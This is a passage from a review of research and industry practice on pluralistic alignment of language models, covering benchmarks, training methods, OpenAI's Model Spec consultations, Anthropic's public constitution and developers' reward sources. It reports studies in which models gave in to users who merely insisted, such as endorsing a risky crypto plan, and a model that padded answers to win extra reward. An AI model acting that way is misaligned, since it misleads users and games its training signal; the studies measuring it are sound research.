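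Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores. However, they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time, so the other seven scores in each comparison still came from people. Ranking all eight models by predicted score gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first in the predicted ranking and seventh in the human one. Some reshuffling is expected because the differences between models are small, but a developer relying on the predicted scores could easily pick the wrong model. The method also needs people's ratings for every question, so it can't replace human raters on new subjects.

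Judges that read answers without such ratings could also mistake repetition for variety. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the distinct opinions in passages that mixed several arguments, and the models tended to count too many.

### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to give several views without being asked. Their data came from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. The training has three steps:

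1. The researchers remove repeated perspectives and add new ones, so that each situation has at least five.
2. The model learns from about 16,000 examples to write a list of perspectives, followed by a summary in ordinary prose for the user.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt. A small text-similarity model matches each listed perspective to at most one reference perspective. An answer can earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for format, and training favours answers that score above the average for their prompt.

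One-to-one matching stops a model from earning credit twice for the same idea. When Fu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model without it, the score on prompts with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 39.4. Without the reward for avoiding repetition, the model wrote longer and longer answers to pick up extra matches.

This reward doesn't penalise invented views. An invented view that differs from the others on the list raises the share of the list that isn't repetition. The method therefore trains for coverage but not for validity.

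The table compares trained models, which were not asked for several views, with models that were. The first score is the average probability, in percent, that an answer expresses the reference perspectives. The second comes from an adjusted version of OvertonBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, so it isn't comparable with the human scores above.

| Model | Fu and colleagues' own test | Adjusted OvertonBench |
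|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, asked for several views | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.4 by 8 points on the researchers' own test, but GPT-5.4, given only an instruction, was slightly ahead on the other benchmark. The researchers' test uses the same kind of reference perspectives as the training data, so part of the gain there probably comes from learning the dataset's phrasing. Training clearly helps small models, and it works when users don't know to ask for other views. But a developer with a large model should try an instruction first, because it needs no training and adds only a little text at run time.

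### A perspective the user selects

Developers can make a model steerable with prompts, profiles or adapters. The cheapest option is a prompt that names a perspective or includes examples of a group's judgements. A profile is a stored summary of what a person or group values, which the software adds to each prompt. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite work in which such summaries predicted people's ratings better than demographic details did. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained for one perspective, that the software loads when a user selects that perspective.

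*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) pairs a large general-purpose model with several 7-billion-parameter community models, each trained on text that represents one community. According to *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), the large model answers from a chosen perspective by selecting one community model and basing its answer on that model's response. It can also produce an Overton answer by summarising the responses of several community models.

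A steerable model has to do more than change its answer when someone names a group. Wu and Bodhwani propose checking whether it moves towards what real members of the group said:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g)$$

Here P_0 is the distribution of the model's answers without the instruction, P_g is the distribution with it, and P_H^g is the distribution of the group's real answers. D measures the distance between two distributions. With two options, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the shares that choose A.

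Suppose 80% of a group chooses A, and the model chooses A half the time by default:

| Model's share for A after naming the group | Distance before | Distance after | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

The model in the last row responds strongly to the group's name but gets the group's preferences backwards. The model in the middle row passes the test because Δ is positive, but it treats every member of the group as if they chose A. A positive Δ is therefore a minimum requirement, and developers should also check the remaining distance.

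Wu and Bodhwani add a useful check for stereotypes by including questions on which groups hardly differ. If 60% of every group chooses A and the model already matches that, naming a group should not change the model's answers. They also recommend rewording the instruction and checking that steering doesn't affect unrelated abilities.

The formula needs survey answers from the group, so it works for Catholics or Brazilians but not directly for "a cautious doctor" or "someone who puts liberty first". For these, a developer could ask people who do that job or hold that value to judge the model's answers. Several of them should judge each answer, because two cautious doctors may disagree about what a cautious doctor would say.

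### Matching a population

The usual measure of how far a model's answers are from a population's is total variation distance:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move between answers to make the two distributions equal. Residents split 50/30/20 on car-free streets, with 50% favoring broad expansion, while a sharpened model policy recommended it 99.4% of the time, so the distance is about 0.49.

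The distance between a model's answers and people's answers can be small even when the model omits an answer that some people chose. In one of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, people split 70/20/10 over three answers and a model splits 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking separately for missing answers.

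The human figures are also estimates. If a population is evenly divided between two answers and only ten people vote, even a perfect model will have a measured distance of about 0.12 on average. With 96 people, the average falls to about 0.04. Differences between models smaller than this sampling error mean little on a single question, though they can become meaningful over many.

A model can also match the whole population while reversing two groups' preferences. For groups of equal size, Wu and Bodhwani's example gives these distances:

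| | People who choose A | Model's share for A | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both groups together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

For the first group, the distance is ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6, and the second group's is the same. A developer forecasting a referendum might not mind these errors, but one using the model to find out what each group thinks would get the wrong answer for both groups. This constructed example doesn't show how common such reversals are, but it is a strong reason to report results for each group.

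For this form of pluralism, *Modular Pluralism* combines the community models' probabilities for each next word:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k \alpha_k P_k(y \mid x)$$

P_k is the distribution from community model k, and α_k is its weight, such as the community's share of the population. At run time, every community model must process the prompt. The researchers argue that running a few 7-billion-parameter models adds little to the computation needed for a main model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

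Whether the result represents the population depends on both the weights and the models. With equal weights, splitting one community into two doubles its influence, even if its members' views stay the same. A community with no model is left out whatever the weights are. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) also objects that the method assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

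Jo instead trained one small model, Llama-3.2 1B, directly on the shares of people who gave each answer. The loss is a soft label extended to more than two options:

$$L = -\sum_y P(y \mid x)\log Q(y \mid x)$$

P is the human distribution and Q is the model's. Because the loss applies to the policy itself, there is no later training stage to exaggerate the majority's lead.

The first test used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Jo's distance measure accounts for how far apart the options are, so confusing "top priority" with "important" adds less distance than confusing it with "should not be done". On questions the model had not seen in training, the average distance was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the dataset. But raising the temperature by the same amount on every question, which only lowers the model's confidence, reduced the distance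 to 0.17. More than half of the improvement could therefore come from lower confidence rather than from learning what people think.

Open answers were harder. In the game show *Family Feud*, 100 people answer questions such as "Besides books, name something people read." Jo trained on a tenth of 8,714 such questions. Total variation on new questions fell from about 0.74 to 0.67, so the model was still far from the human answers. On about 20% of new questions, none of its answers matched a human one, down from about 30% before training.

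Training on one topic helped with others when opinions on them were related, as with politics and trust in institutions, but the model trained on *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively. These results come from a workshop paper about one very small model, and larger models may behave differently. Still, they give developers a reason to test abilities that seem unrelated to the training.

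### When the user states an opinion

A model could match a population's distribution of opinions perfectly by agreeing with everyone. Suppose each resident tells the model what they think about car-free streets, and the model replies that they are right. Its answers would split 50/30/20, as the residents' opinions do, so the total variation distance would be zero, but no resident would hear another point of view.

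Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that this is a serious gap in how researchers test pluralism. RLHF may encourage the problem, because annotators sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' open-ended answers with claims from real online discussions, and found that the answers covered fewer of these claims when the user had revealed a belief.

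Vishwarupe and colleagues measured how models respond when a user pushes back. In one example, a user plans to put their whole emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model warns against it, the user complains that the model is too cautious, and the model then endorses the plan. The researchers call this capitulation because the user has given no new reason.

Their Pluralistic Repair Score rates the model's answer after each such push:

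$$\text{PRS} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} S_t\, G_t\, R_t$$

T is the set of answers given under pressure. S_t is 1 if the answer acknowledges the limits of its perspective, and G_t is 1 if it names the conflict with other views or with the evidence. R_t is 1 if the model justifies keeping its position or changes it for a good reason, 0.5 if its reasons are mixed, and 0 if it gives in. The three scores are multiplied, so an answer that fails on any of them scores zero.

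The researchers wrote 198 conversations, each with an opening claim and a scripted push, and ran them all on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of them on GPT-4o. Three coders from outside the research team rated the answers:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73% | 81% |
| Changes of position that were capitulation | 49% | 62% |
| Changes of position made for a good reason | 18% | 11% |
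| Average Pluralistic Repair Score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Both models did best on claims that someone could check, and worst on personal and professional matters.

The study shows that two widely used models often gave way when a user merely insisted, but the exact rates are less reliable. The coders had to record unclear cases as capitulation, which raises the reported capitulation rate, although the paper describes it as a lower bound. In a third of the conversations the user's claim was broadly correct, so some of the movement towards it may have improved the answer.

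The average score is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. The formula caps it at the share of answers under pressure that acknowledge their own limits. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that share was 11.6%, yet the average score was 0.21. Both figures can be right only if the average leaves out almost half of the conversations or uses a looser formula. The simpler rates in the table don't depend on this formula, so they are better evidence than the score.

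Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small, that real users may push back differently, and that someone has to decide what counts as a good reason. A coder who accepts only published research would score yielding to an appeal to lived experience as capitulation, while another would accept the appeal as a good reason. They suggest reporting how the score changes with the coders' standards.

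### How much evidence there is

Wu and Bodhwani give a rough idea of how often researchers test pluralism against real people. They reviewed 70 works available by 14 October 2026, and looked for those that stated both a pluralistic aim and the population whose judgements would define success. Only 29 did. Some of these tested several combinations, which produced 38 entries:

| Aim | Population as a whole | Countries and regions | Subgroups |
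|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

None of the eligible works tested whether answers cover the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. OvertonBench can show that an answer omits a viewpoint, but it sorts people by opinion and doesn't test whether an answer covers, say, the different views among older Americans. Wu and Bodhwani suggest filling this gap by asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question and recording which views each group considers defensible.

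The counts are approximate because a single coder classified the works and the search was not exhaustive. They may also be too high, since one of the four Overton entries is Fu and colleagues' training method, which uses reference perspectives that a language model generated and people then reviewed.

The studies with the best human evidence mostly did not train models for these aims. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked more than a thousand people whether they felt represented, but they tested existing models. Among the studies that did train models, Fu and colleagues relied mainly on automated judges, and Jo compared the model's outputs with answers people had given earlier. A natural next step would be to show new participants answers from a trained model and from the original model, and ask which made them feel better represented.

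These two training studies were also limited to small models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.4's performance with a simple instruction suggests that a large model may gain less than the small ones did. Both methods helped less on new questions than on familiar material. Jo's model had a total variation, where lower is better, of 0.60 on the *Family Feud* questions it had trained on and 0.67 on new ones.

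There is less evidence about side effects. GPT-5.4 rated the answers of Fu and colleagues' trained models higher for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. But those answers were about the same kind of contested situation as the training data, so the ratings wouldn't show whether a model had become worse at programming or more willing to help with a dangerous request. Ali and colleagues measured toxicity after a different kind of training, but toxicity is only one part of safety. A developer would need to run its usual capability and safety tests before and after training, and include requests where offering several points of view would be a mistake.

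None of the experiments in this section involved people using a deployed product for their own purposes. Participants in OvertonBench read answers to questions the researchers had assigned and judged only whether their own view appeared. Someone who wants help with a decision may find six viewpoints tiresome, or may never open the setting that offers them. Wu and Bodhwani point out that comparing fixed answers can't show whether users can find other views, steer a model predictably or correct its mistaken assumptions about them. A developer could study this by giving some users a choice of perspectives and others the ordinary model, then asking both groups after a few weeks whether they understood the views they disagreed with and got the help they wanted.

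## What developers have adopted

Most experiments on pluralistic training used small models with few users. Outsiders rely largely on developers' own posts, written specifications and technical reports for evidence about deployed models. Discussions of this evidence often conflate four practices: consulting the public about a developer's written rules, training on several attribute rewards, letting each user adjust the model, and using group rewards and training data that preserve disagreement.

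Of these, only group rewards and disagreement-preserving data change how training handles conflicts between people. Ten developers have published enough to compare: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, NVIDIA, Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek, Mistral, the non-profit institute Ai2 and the Swiss Apertus project. They commonly use separate rewards for different qualities or tasks and personalise their chat products, and they occasionally consult the public. Their main technical reports describe neither group rewards nor training labels designed to preserve disagreement.

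### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some of the changes it made to the Spec in February 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a fuller attempt to turn people's preferences into changes to the Spec.

The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best behaviour is debatable. For every prompt they saw four answers, one from GPT-4o and three written to cover different realistic opinions about how to respond. This avoids the near-identical candidate answers that Zhang, Milli and colleagues warned about. Participants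 ranked the four answers, explained their ranking, scored the answers against prepared criteria and wrote criteria of their own.

OpenAI then gave the same answers to GPT-5 Thinking and told it to rank them according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with this Model Spec Ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about the limits of acceptable speech, such as political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

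The 80% figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs of answers, a random ranking would agree with a participant half the time. The average could also hide a dissatisfied minority. If three-quarters of participants agreed with the ranker on 90% of pairs and the rest agreed on 50%, the average would still be 80%. The ranker also applies the Spec imperfectly. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings, so some of the agreement may reflect what people generally like in an answer rather than support for the written rules.

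OpenAI tried two methods of turning the gaps into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. For example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model in one conversation to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read the responses of a much larger sample in this way.

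The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review, which adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary summary, gives three outcomes:

| Subject | What participants wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Clarified that the Spec allows it, whatever the topic |
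| Political content tailored to particular people | More of it allowed | Kept its restrictions, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Allowed | Deferred it for more research and product work |

According to OwnYourAI, a vendor's site, the Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" and, with the adopted change, now allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", including content about a specific politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of an individual or demographic group for manipulation.

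By OpenAI's definitions this is a clarification, meaning that participants wanted something the existing principles already supported. On tailored political content, where participants wanted a different principle, the company kept its own. It had a serious reason, because somebody ranking four answers to one prompt can't judge what would happen if campaigns generated millions of personalised messages. But the outcome shows that participants were witnesses, in the sense Coyne's distinction suggests, and had no authority to settle the matter. OpenAI also didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

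OpenAI's August 2025 project used survey responses from many people to adjust a single set of defaults. It focused on preferences that were shared across participants and left their disagreements for later research. OpenAI recognises that some of these disagreements reveal cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone", and suggests that future work could define multiple defaults, each reflecting a different perspective or value system. It released the survey data publicly, which would let other researchers study the disagreements.

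### One set of defaults in 2026

The next editions of the Spec kept adjustable defaults. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override, and says these defaults won't suit every user or context.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes hard rules and, below them, defaults of two strengths. The hard rules cover matters such as catastrophic risk, direct physical harm and breaking the law, and nobody outside the company can override them. The model can depart from weaker defaults, such as tone and style, when the context suggests that a user would like something different. It should depart from firmer ones, such as truthfulness and objectivity, only if someone explicitly asks.

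OpenAI describes collective alignment as one way for the public to influence the document, along with feedback forms and published criticism, but the decisions remain internal. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI reports that employees often reach consensus once they write a trade-off down precisely. That is encouraging for drafting, but people who work at one company are likely to disagree less than its users do.

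By March 2026 the Spec had separate provisions for one group, users under 18. They add safeguards for minors rather than setting defaults based on a different set of values, so they do not implement the idea raised in 2025.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions need to understand human values well enough to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The new edition is organised around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Few people would object to any of these values in general, but they conflict in particular cases, and listing them doesn't determine how much weight each deserves.

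According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI revised its Model Spec to remove most of the detailed guidance on style, which should now adapt to what people prefer. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects these preferences to vary with language, culture and the individual. This approach suits the many disagreements over length and format that Zhang and colleagues found.

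Political and moral perspectives get different treatment. A user can ask the model to argue from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses that the user would like it. The newsletter thezvi quotes an example from the new Spec in which a user who said in an earlier conversation that they were a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far courts should defer to government agencies. The recommended answer gives both the supporters' and the critics' case, while the one marked as bad presents the ruling as a conservative majority's attack on the agencies.

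In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, this approach combines something close to Overton pluralism by default with steerable pluralism on request. It also guards against models' tendency, measured by Vishwarupe and colleagues, to yield to whatever the user seems to believe. It does not provide distributional pluralism, and the company still decides which views a balanced answer includes.

Deciding what counts as style is partly a value judgment. The commentary in thezvi objects that OpenAI classed earlier instructions to love humanity and be curious as style guidance when it removed or reduced them. Users can still ask for those qualities, but anyone who doesn't think to ask gets the default.

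None of this shows how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and doesn't try to describe its whole training process there. The company has released Model Spec Evals, which its post on the suite describes as a set of test scenarios that measures how well models follow the document. A high score would mean that a model behaves as the Spec prescribes, but OpenAI would need to ask people again to find out whether the Spec represents the public. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI is exploring new ways to teach the Spec's values and has promised to share the results. Infobae reports that the company has invited comments on the values and trade-offs it chose.

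### Anthropic's public constitution

Two years before OpenAI's survey, Anthropic tried to link consultation to training more directly. Its models learn partly through Constitutional AI, a method that replaces many human comparisons with a model's judgements. Developers write principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful". A grader model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers then train a preference model on these choices and use it as the reward. They can therefore change the reward by changing the principles, without collecting new human comparisons.

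For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write the principles. They sought a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography, but restricted it to people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because participants in unscreened pilots had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The screening made the exercise workable, but it left out people who pay little attention to AI and may still be affected by it.

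Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or technically impossible, which left 275. If nearly all the votes were on these, each received about 139. Two opinion groups of equal size would then each have cast about 70 votes per statement, enough to estimate a group's support to within roughly 12 percentage points.

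Polis found two groups of people who voted differently, although they agreed on most statements. Anthropic kept only statements that passed a threshold of support in both groups. This excluded one statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between answers.

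When two principles conflict and each is popular with only one group, that process drops both, so neither group gets a model that follows its view. Requiring support from both groups protects each from principles it strongly opposes, which a simple majority vote would not do. But a grader still has to pick an answer to a question about liberty and welfare, and it does so using the remaining principles and its earlier training, which settles the disagreement in a way nobody voted on.

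About half of the concepts and values in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. For example, its principles included giving balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation and being understanding towards people with disabilities.

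Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a small model of the time. They differed only in their constitution, so any difference between them should come from the principles. The results were as follows:

| Test | Model with the public constitution, compared with Anthropic's |
|---|---|
| Language understanding and mathematics | No significant difference |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, judged by people | No significant difference |
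| Stereotype bias across nine social dimensions | Lower on all nine |
| Political opinions on survey questions | Similar, and both closer to liberals than to conservatives |

The bias result fits the text of the constitution, since one of the largest reductions was for disability. Still, Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small, and as the only one in the tests it chose. Both models used the same training prompts, and some of the public's principles may not have been very relevant to them. Anthropic considers this a likely mistake that could explain why the two models ended up so similar.

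On survey questions, the public model's answers were generally slightly less similar to Americans' answers than the other model's were. This shows that a model trained on publicly chosen rules can be a poor guide to public opinion. The participants were writing rules for a chatbot and weren't asking it to share their opinions. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues later published the work as a research paper, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

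The experiment also had one documented, though limited, effect on a deployed model. According to the Claude 3 model card from March 2024, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution because of the public process. The principle had broad support and conflicted with little else, so Anthropic could adopt it without choosing between groups.

Anthropic replaced that list of principles in January 2026 with a much longer constitution, which explains its reasoning and relies more on judgement. The constitution compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people with deep moral and political differences. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral language and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. Where ethical traditions conflict, the document favours cooperation,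 compromise and terms that a wide range of people could accept.

This resembles the reasoning for choosing answer Y in the three-group example, where Y was no group's favourite but all three could tolerate it. The company chose this way of handling disagreement, and people who think one side of a moral dispute is plainly right may not consider it neutral. The constitution states an aim for the finished model, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic fits separate rewards to different groups.

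### What personalisation changes

Users can adjust many deployed models more easily than they can influence the rules behind them. OpenAI offers custom instructions, memory and a choice of personalities. Meta AI, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Mistral's Le Chat can also remember information about a user between conversations, according to their developers' 2025 product announcements.

These features work by adding text to the model's input. In an example that Infobae takes from the October 2026 Spec, a user tells the model that predictable working hours matter to them and later asks it to compare two job offers. The model can use that priority if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. The same model could serve another user who cares most about salary, because its input would include different text about that user.

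Unlike VPL or LoRe, a memory feature does not need a reward fitted to each user. The developer can train one policy on one pooled reward to follow many kinds of instruction. How well this works depends partly on what the annotators rewarded. If most of them disliked a perspective, training may have made the model worse at expressing it, and a user's instruction may not restore that ability.

New users and people who ignore the settings still get the default behaviour. OpenAI cites the power of defaults as a reason to consult the public, even though it invests in custom personalities.

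### Where current rewards come from

The most detailed evidence about training comes from technical reports that developers publish with their models. Many of these reports date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may use different methods. The reports describe several sources of reward, which developers often combine in the same training run.

Developers still use human comparisons. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes asking annotators to compare two answers and record how strongly they preferred one. Meta trained on pairs with a clear preference and discarded those in which the answers were similar. It used one reward model for Llama 3, after using separate helpfulness and safety rewards for Llama 2. This change did not make the training less pluralistic, because the two earlier rewards measured different attributes of an answer rather than different people's preferences.

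The reward model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) predicts separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which the developer can combine in a weighted sum. NVIDIA trained it on the original release of HelpSteer2, which had already lost much of the disagreement between annotators.

Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes averaging the parameters of reward models trained on human feedback. This resembles the averaging of policies in rewarded soups, but its purpose is to make one reward more reliable. Google combined this reward with others for code that runs correctly and for mathematical answers that match a known solution.

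Other developers get much of their preference data from **AI feedback**, in which a model replaces the human annotator. For *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 had GPT-4o rate answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 averaged the four ratings, then used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and a lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. For *Olmo 3* (2025), it built preference pairs by taking the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. No person has to compare the answers in such a pair, so it contains no record of human disagreement to preserve.

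A **rubric reward** gives the judge a list of criteria. OpenAI researchers described an early version in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). A model checked whether an answer had specific properties, such as a judgemental tone in a refusal, and the researchers added the resulting safety score to a separate reward for helpfulness. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports using a model to judge answers to general tasks, with a rubric for each prompt. Rubrics make the standard easier to inspect than a single learned score does. A developer could also represent several groups by writing a rubric for each, but the DeepSeek report doesn't describe doing so.

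**Automatically checkable rewards** require no judge of quality. Software rewards the model when its mathematical answer matches the known solution or its program passes the tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used these rewards for reasoning tasks, then added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness when training on general requests. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) describes rewards for correctness, format, length and answering in the user's language. These methods suit tasks where a single default is appropriate.

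The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using different kinds of reward for different tasks. Qwen3's general training covers more than 20 tasks and uses fixed rules where they apply, a model that compares answers with a reference where one exists, and a reward model trained on human preferences for open-ended requests. Disagreement over values is most likely to matter for the open-ended requests, where the report describes a single score for each answer.

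Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre, comes closer to treating contested questions separately. The *Apertus* technical report (2025) describes separating out prompts on controversial subjects and having a language model score the answers against a written Swiss AI Charter, while an existing reward model scored answers to ordinary prompts. The project also surveyed a small sample of Swiss residents about the charter's principles. This applies the idea of using different aggregation rules for different kinds of prompt, though the project still judges every answer to a controversial prompt by one charter.

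### The record by developer

Meta also consulted the public in 2023, through a Community Forum run with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed principles for AI chatbots. Meta later released the Community Alignment preference data, but has not disclosed whether a deployed model was trained on this data.

In the table, "not disclosed" means that the listed sources don't describe the practice. The developer may still use it.

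| Developer | Consultation on rules or principles | Separate rewards for attributes or tasks | User personalisation | Group rewards or preserved disagreement | Public sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people, 2025 | Safety rules and helpfulness | Instructions, memory, personalities | Not disclosed | OpenAI on the survey, OpenAI on the Spec, rule-based rewards paper |
| Anthropic | About 1,000 Americans, 2023 | Not disclosed for current models | Memory | Not disclosed | Anthropic on the experiment, Claude 3 model card, 2026 constitution, 2025 product announcement |
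| Meta | Community Forum, 2023 | Two for Llama 2, one for Llama 3 | Memory | Not disclosed for deployed models | Stanford forum, Llama reports, 2025 product announcement |
| Google | Not disclosed | Human feedback, code and mathematics | Memory in Gemini | Not disclosed | Gemma 3 report, 2025 product announcement |
| NVIDIA | Not disclosed | Five attributes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nemotron-4 report |
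| Qwen | Not disclosed | Rules, reference answers and human preferences | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Qwen3 report |
| DeepSeek | Not disclosed | Checkable tasks, helpfulness, harmlessness, rubrics | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | DeepSeek-R1 and V3.2 reports |
| Mistral | Not disclosed | Correctness, format, length, language | Memory in Le Chat | Not disclosed | Magistral report, 2025 product announcement |
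| Ai2 | Not disclosed | AI ratings of four attributes, checkable tasks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 reports |
| Apertus | Small survey of Swiss residents | Charter score or general reward, depending on the prompt | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Apertus report |

Ai2 and Apertus release their training data and code as well as a report, so a method missing from their accounts was probably not used to train their models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish far less about how they train their flagship models. Either could keep annotator identifiers, fit rewards to different groups or train on soft labels without outsiders being able to tell. The evidence therefore supports firmer conclusions about the open developers' published recipes than about the companies whose chatbots have the most users.

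## Why adoption has stayed limited

Developers seldom explain why they train on a single pooled reward. Coyne found that technical reports often explain annotation choices only partially, implicitly or not at all. A 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that reports on major models virtually stopped describing annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022. Most explanations for limited uptake are therefore inferences from how the methods work. Experiments or developers' statements support a few of them, but the statements concern related decisions, such as what to write in a specification, and don't directly address group rewards.

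### What a panel costs

The first explanation most people would think of is cost. It is an inference, but published pay rates make it possible to check.

Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's 1,500 participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or 1,750 hours and £15,750 in total. The participants rated answers at 27,172 points in their conversations, so each rated turn took about 3.9 minutes and cost about £0.58. These figures include the opening survey and the time spent writing prompts, so comparing answers alone might be quicker. But the researchers had told the models to keep answers to 50 words, and longer ones take longer to read.

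Zhang, Milli and colleagues paid Community Alignment's annotators much more, between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their country and education. If a developer had 10,000 contested prompts and ten groups, and each judgement took 3.9 minutes, the wages would be:

| Raters per prompt | Judgements | At £9 an hour | At $28 an hour | At $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in total | 10,000 | £5,800 | $18,000 | $58,000 |
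| One from each group | 100,000 | £58,000 | $180,000 | $580,000 |
| 27 from each group | 2.7 million | £1.6 million | $4.9 million | $15.7 million |
| 96 from each group | 9.6 million | £5.6 million | $17.3 million | $55.6 million |

With 96 raters per group, the developer would know each group's split on each prompt to within 10 percentage points, at 960 times the cost of one rater per prompt. (With 27, it has to assume that the groups are fairly alike.) The work would take about 618,000 hours, or a year for nearly 390 full-time raters. If each person made only 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, the developer would have to recruit about 143,000 people. These figures exclude recruitment, platform fees and quality checks.

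Having evaluators discuss each prompt costs more than having them vote. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), a study of collective reasoning, paid each member of its four-person groups a fixed £9, plus possible bonuses, for about 35 minutes, including the wait for others to join. At that rate, having one group discuss each of 10,000 prompts would cost £360,000 before bonuses.

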